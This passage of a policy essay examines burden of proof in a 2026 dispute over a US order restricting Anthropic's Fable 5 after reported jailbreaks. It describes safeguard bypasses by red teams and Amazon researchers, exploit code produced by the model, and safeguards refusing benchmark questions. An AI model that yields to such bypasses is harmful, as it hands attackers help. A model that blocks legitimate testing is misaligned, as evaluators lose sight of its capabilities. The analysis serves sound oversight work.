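But a restriction takes something away from people who have done nothing wrong, and a government that can impose one without evidence can also impose one for bad reasons. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. He would have had less need to guess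 if the government had published its evidence.

A government may also know things that a developer cannot find out, such as what a foreign intelligence service can already do. It makes little sense to ask the developer to prove such things.

This suggests a third position, that each side should prove what it is best placed to know, and prove more when the stakes are higher. A developer about to publish a model's weights should have to supply the evidence first, because nobody can undo the release. When a closed model already has millions of users, the government should at least have to say what it is worried about. In an emergency, the government could act first and give its evidence within days.

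Putting the burden on whoever can test the claim cheaply also makes silence informative. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials think a claim is 60 percent likely. If it is true, the developer will publish a convincing test 90 percent of the time. If it is false, the developer will manage to produce one only 20 percent of the time. When no test appears, the probability that the claim is true falls to

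(0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 16 percent

The same reasoning applies less strongly to a government that will not show its evidence. Officials may have a good reason to keep a report secret if it explains how to get past a model's safeguards. They can still show it to the developer, who already has the model.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. That day Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that his colleagues had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). They had got malicious answers to single questions within hours. After two more days of testing, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

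Amazon's researchers had separately found a way past the safeguards. SiliconANGLE cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials to warn them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had declined a White House request to fix or withdraw Fable 5. Sacks is a long-standing critic of Anthropic, so his account is not neutral.

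On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened it with criminal charges if it disobeyed (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026)). Bloomberg later obtained the letter. 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the letter, reports that Anthropic would need a licence, which officials would consider case by case. Lutnick cited a law on civilian technology that foreign militaries could use for intelligence purposes, but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The department declined to comment.

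Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, calls it "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

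Anthropic replied the same evening. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had seen a report it believed had prompted the order. It called the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed minor and already known, and named GPT-5.5 as one public model with the same level of capability. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

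Anthropic gave much better evidence in its post of 30 June. It named two more models that could find the same flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including three from other companies and the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The results for Anthropic's older models matter because the order did not cover those models, so Anthropic was still selling the demonstrated capability. If the government's only concern was the capability in the report, the order did almost nothing to reduce the risk.

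### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's comparison. Neither post identified the software or the flaws, described the instructions each model received, or gave the number of attempts and false alarms. So someone with a GPT-5.5 account did not know what to test it on, and Fable 5 was unavailable until 1 July.

Keeping the bypass secret was reasonable, but Anthropic could have published the number of attempts without helping an attacker. It could probably also have named any flaws that developers had already fixed. As it was, the public had to take the company's word for the result and the government's word that there was a danger.

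The two sides may also have been arguing about different things. Anthropic's claim was about what the bypass had produced, while the government may have been worried about what it could produce next. Even if everything produced so far was available elsewhere, the same bypass might later produce something that was not.

Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow, and that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the safeguards were strong, although Davies's post suggests that at least one team thought it was getting closer. But testing GPT-5.5 could not have provided this evidence, because it is about Fable 5's safeguards.

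The exploit demonstration is also awkward for Anthropic. It described what the bypass unlocked as routine defensive work, but its later post on the classifiers listed exploit development as a high-risk use that it intended to block. Both descriptions could be fair if the exploit was so simple that even Haiku 4.5 could write it, but outsiders had no way to tell whether it was that simple.

### How the order ended

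On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected US organisations. Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", according to the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The newsletter's publisher discloses that its founder, Andrew Ng, is on Amazon's board. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns.

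By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Nobody seems to have ruled on the availability claim. If officials had fully accepted it, they would have had little reason to want the technique blocked, since users could get the same result from other models. Rejecting it would have meant explaining why Opus 4.8 could stay on the market. A negotiated settlement let both sides avoid the question, but the foreign-availability procedure for ordinary goods ends with a finding that other companies can use.

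Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If the company was right about the other models, the classifier made the product worse for its customers without limiting what attackers could do.

### How likely the claim has to be

A decision-maker who is unsure whether the availability claim is true has to consider how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Let A be the harm from wrongly accepting it and allowing a model that gives attackers something new. Let R be the harm from wrongly rejecting it and losing the model's benefits, although attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

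Acting on the claim goes wrong only if the claim is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × A. Refusing to act goes wrong only if the claim is true, so the expected cost is p × R. Acting is therefore better when

(1 − p) × A < p × R

which is the same as

p > A ÷ (A + R)

If wrongly accepting the claim that a capability is already widely available would do as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the claim only has to be more likely true than false. If wrongly accepting it would do 20 times as much harm, the probability that it is true has to be above 20 ÷ 21, or about 95 percent.

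In the examples below, the costs are invented, and officials discover and correct any mistake they can after a month.

| Situation | A | R | The claim must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes are equally costly | 1 | 1 | 50 percent |
| Wrong acceptance is much worse | 20 | 1 | 95 percent |
| The restriction also hampers defenders | 20 | 5 | 80 percent |
| Nobody can withdraw the model | 120 | 1 | 99 percent |

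A restriction that hampers defenders raises R, because the people who repair software lose a tool that attackers can replace. A group of cybersecurity executives similarly warned in June that the order could help America's adversaries (ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026)). The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight. If such losses make a mistaken restriction five times as harmful, the bar falls from 95 to 80 percent.

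A is higher when a release can't be reversed. A developer can withdraw a closed model after a month, but the damage from an open-weight model continues until attackers could have got the same ability elsewhere. If that takes six months, A rises from 20 to 120. R stays the same because a developer that wrongly withholds the weights can still publish them a month later.

If a developer must show with 95 percent certainty that a capability is already widely available, a doubt of just over 5 percent is enough to justify a restriction, and a government can nearly always find that much doubt. This is a good reason to make officials produce some specific evidence, even when they only have to establish a small doubt.

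It is also a reason to test the claim quickly. Suppose wrongly allowing the model for a month does 20 units of harm, wrongly restricting it for a month does 1, and the claim is 90 percent likely to be true. The expected harm is then 2 units from allowing the model for a month and 0.9 from restricting it for a month. If a reliable test takes three days, restricting the model for only that long reduces the expected harm to about 0.09. Anthropic's comparison did not take long, since the company had already checked some other models when it replied on 12 June. Officials should not have needed the 18 days that the order lasted to repeat it.

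A three-day restriction may cause more than a tenth of the disruption of a month-long one, though, because much of the disruption comes at the start, when customers have to switch to another model. It also matters which claim is tested. In June, the results from many other models made it very likely that the demonstrated capability was available elsewhere, but it was harder to be 95 percent sure that no bypass of Fable 5 would give attackers anything more.

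The costs in the formula have to be estimated separately. A developer has an incentive to underestimate A, and officials who would be blamed for an attack have an incentive to underestimate R. If both sides published their estimates, readers could at least see whether they disagreed about the evidence or about the costs. The formula also assumes that the release is harmless if the claim is true, which is often wrong when attackers can combine models or when the danger is an accident.

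### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, has rules for a provider that relies on a comparison with another model. The part that covers the most advanced models is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Companies that sign the Code normally have to assess all of a model's major risks in full and have independent testers evaluate it. They can skip some of this, including the independent tests, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The company has to justify that comparison in a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator.

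A model can serve as the reference if it meets three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office.
- The provider has "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

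The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous capability, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The provider must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

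A provider automatically meets the visibility condition if the reference model is its own, or if it has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the parameters. Otherwise it has to show that it knows enough about the model, which would be hard for a company with only a customer's account for a rival's closed model. Downloading an open-weight model provides the parameters, but not necessarily the other information. The less a provider knows about the reference model, the wider the safety margin it must leave.

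Anthropic's June comparison would not have met these conditions. Anthropic had little visibility into GPT-5.5. It knew Opus 4.8 thoroughly, but Fable 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 would have failed the benchmark comparison. The Code's test is whether the whole model is as safe with regard to a risk such as cyberattacks, and matching results on a few flaws cannot show that.

The Code's test also differs from an ordinary availability claim because the reference model must be "safe". A developer that says "others can already do it" may be pointing to a dangerous model with no safeguards. Under the Code, that model could not be the reference if there were reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable, so one careless company cannot lower the standard for everyone else.

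The Code also requires providers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for calling a model's risks acceptable would no longer hold. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time in AI, since open-weight models have recently taken about as long to catch up with closed ones.

A more serious weakness is that a successful comparison removes some of the checks that could show it was wrong. A provider that considers its model similarly safe does not need to let outsiders evaluate it or give them free access for later research, and it may not have to publish a summary of its report. The AI Office still sees the justification, but must spot any mistakes without the usual outside evidence.

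The Code treats theft differently. Providers normally have to protect a model's parameters from hackers and disloyal employees, but this duty does not apply if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. That second model does not have to be safe, and the provider does not have to know how it was made. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one, whether or not the free one is dangerous.

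"Inferior" is hard to interpret, as "less powerful" was in the defunct American rule on model weights. A model that is worse overall may still be worth stealing for one dangerous skill. The Code does not say whether the model has to be worse at everything, but it tells companies to interpret its rules in light of their purpose, which is to reduce major risks. That favours requiring the model to be inferior at every dangerous task. As open-weight models improve, this question will affect more models.

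### Who should judge

In June, the company that wanted its restricted model back in use supplied the public evidence, and the department that had imposed the restriction decided when to lift it. Other evaluators would have had different access and interests.

| Judge | Access | Where its interests lean |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full access to its own model, a customer's access to closed rivals | Towards availability when it wants to release a model, and towards exclusivity when it wants to sell one |
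| A competitor | Full access to its own model, a customer's access to the developer's | Towards calling the rival's model dangerous, or claiming to match it |
| A security vendor | Usually a customer's access, sometimes early access | Towards showing that customers need its product whichever model they use |
| A government institute | Often early access without safeguards, and perhaps secret intelligence | Towards its government's policy |
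| An independent laboratory | A customer's access unless developers grant more | Towards keeping its funding and its access |

One organisation can have several of these interests at once. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) points out that Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models, and Amazon also develops its own models. It stood to lose from the shutdown as an investor and host, which makes its warning harder to dismiss as self-serving, but it stood to gain as a competitor. Little can therefore be inferred from its motives about whether the warning was justified, and someone still had to repeat the tests.

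A government institute has the best access. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so its staff would have found it difficult to conclude that the order was a mistake. That makes their favourable view of the old safeguards more credible, although it comes from Anthropic's summary and concerns the safeguards, not the rival models.

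The UK's institute is less dependent on the US government and had already publicly criticised Fable 5's safeguards. But the order covered all foreign nationals, apparently including the institute's British staff. By cutting off foreign testers, a government can prevent some of the best-qualified people from checking its claims.

Independent laboratories can have too little access to measure a model at all. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards interfered with outside tests by refusing questions or passing them to Opus 4.8. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science from 93 percent to 56 percent, and its rank from second to 94th.

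Fable 5 scored 22 percent overall on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, and GPT-5.5 scored 24 percent. Some of Fable 5's answers came from Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't prove that the two models were equally capable, though someone could cite it that way. Such tests also cannot show what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards, which was the question in June.

The EU Code's requirements for outside testing would solve much of this problem where they apply. Providers must give outside evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators must not depend on the provider financially or let it control their conclusions, so Amazon would probably not qualify as an independent judge of Anthropic's models.

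Testing an availability claim also requires access to the rival's model, and the rival may not want to help. If OpenAI had confirmed in June that GPT-5.5 could do everything in Amazon's report, it would have supported Anthropic but given the government a reason to restrict GPT-5.5. A judge therefore needs the authority to test both models, or at least an agreement with both companies made before a dispute begins.

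When no single judge is both neutral and well informed, the best substitute is agreement between judges with different interests. For example, a competitor, two government institutes and a security company, which had no obvious interest in common, all found GLM-5.3 unusually good at hacking for an open-weight model.
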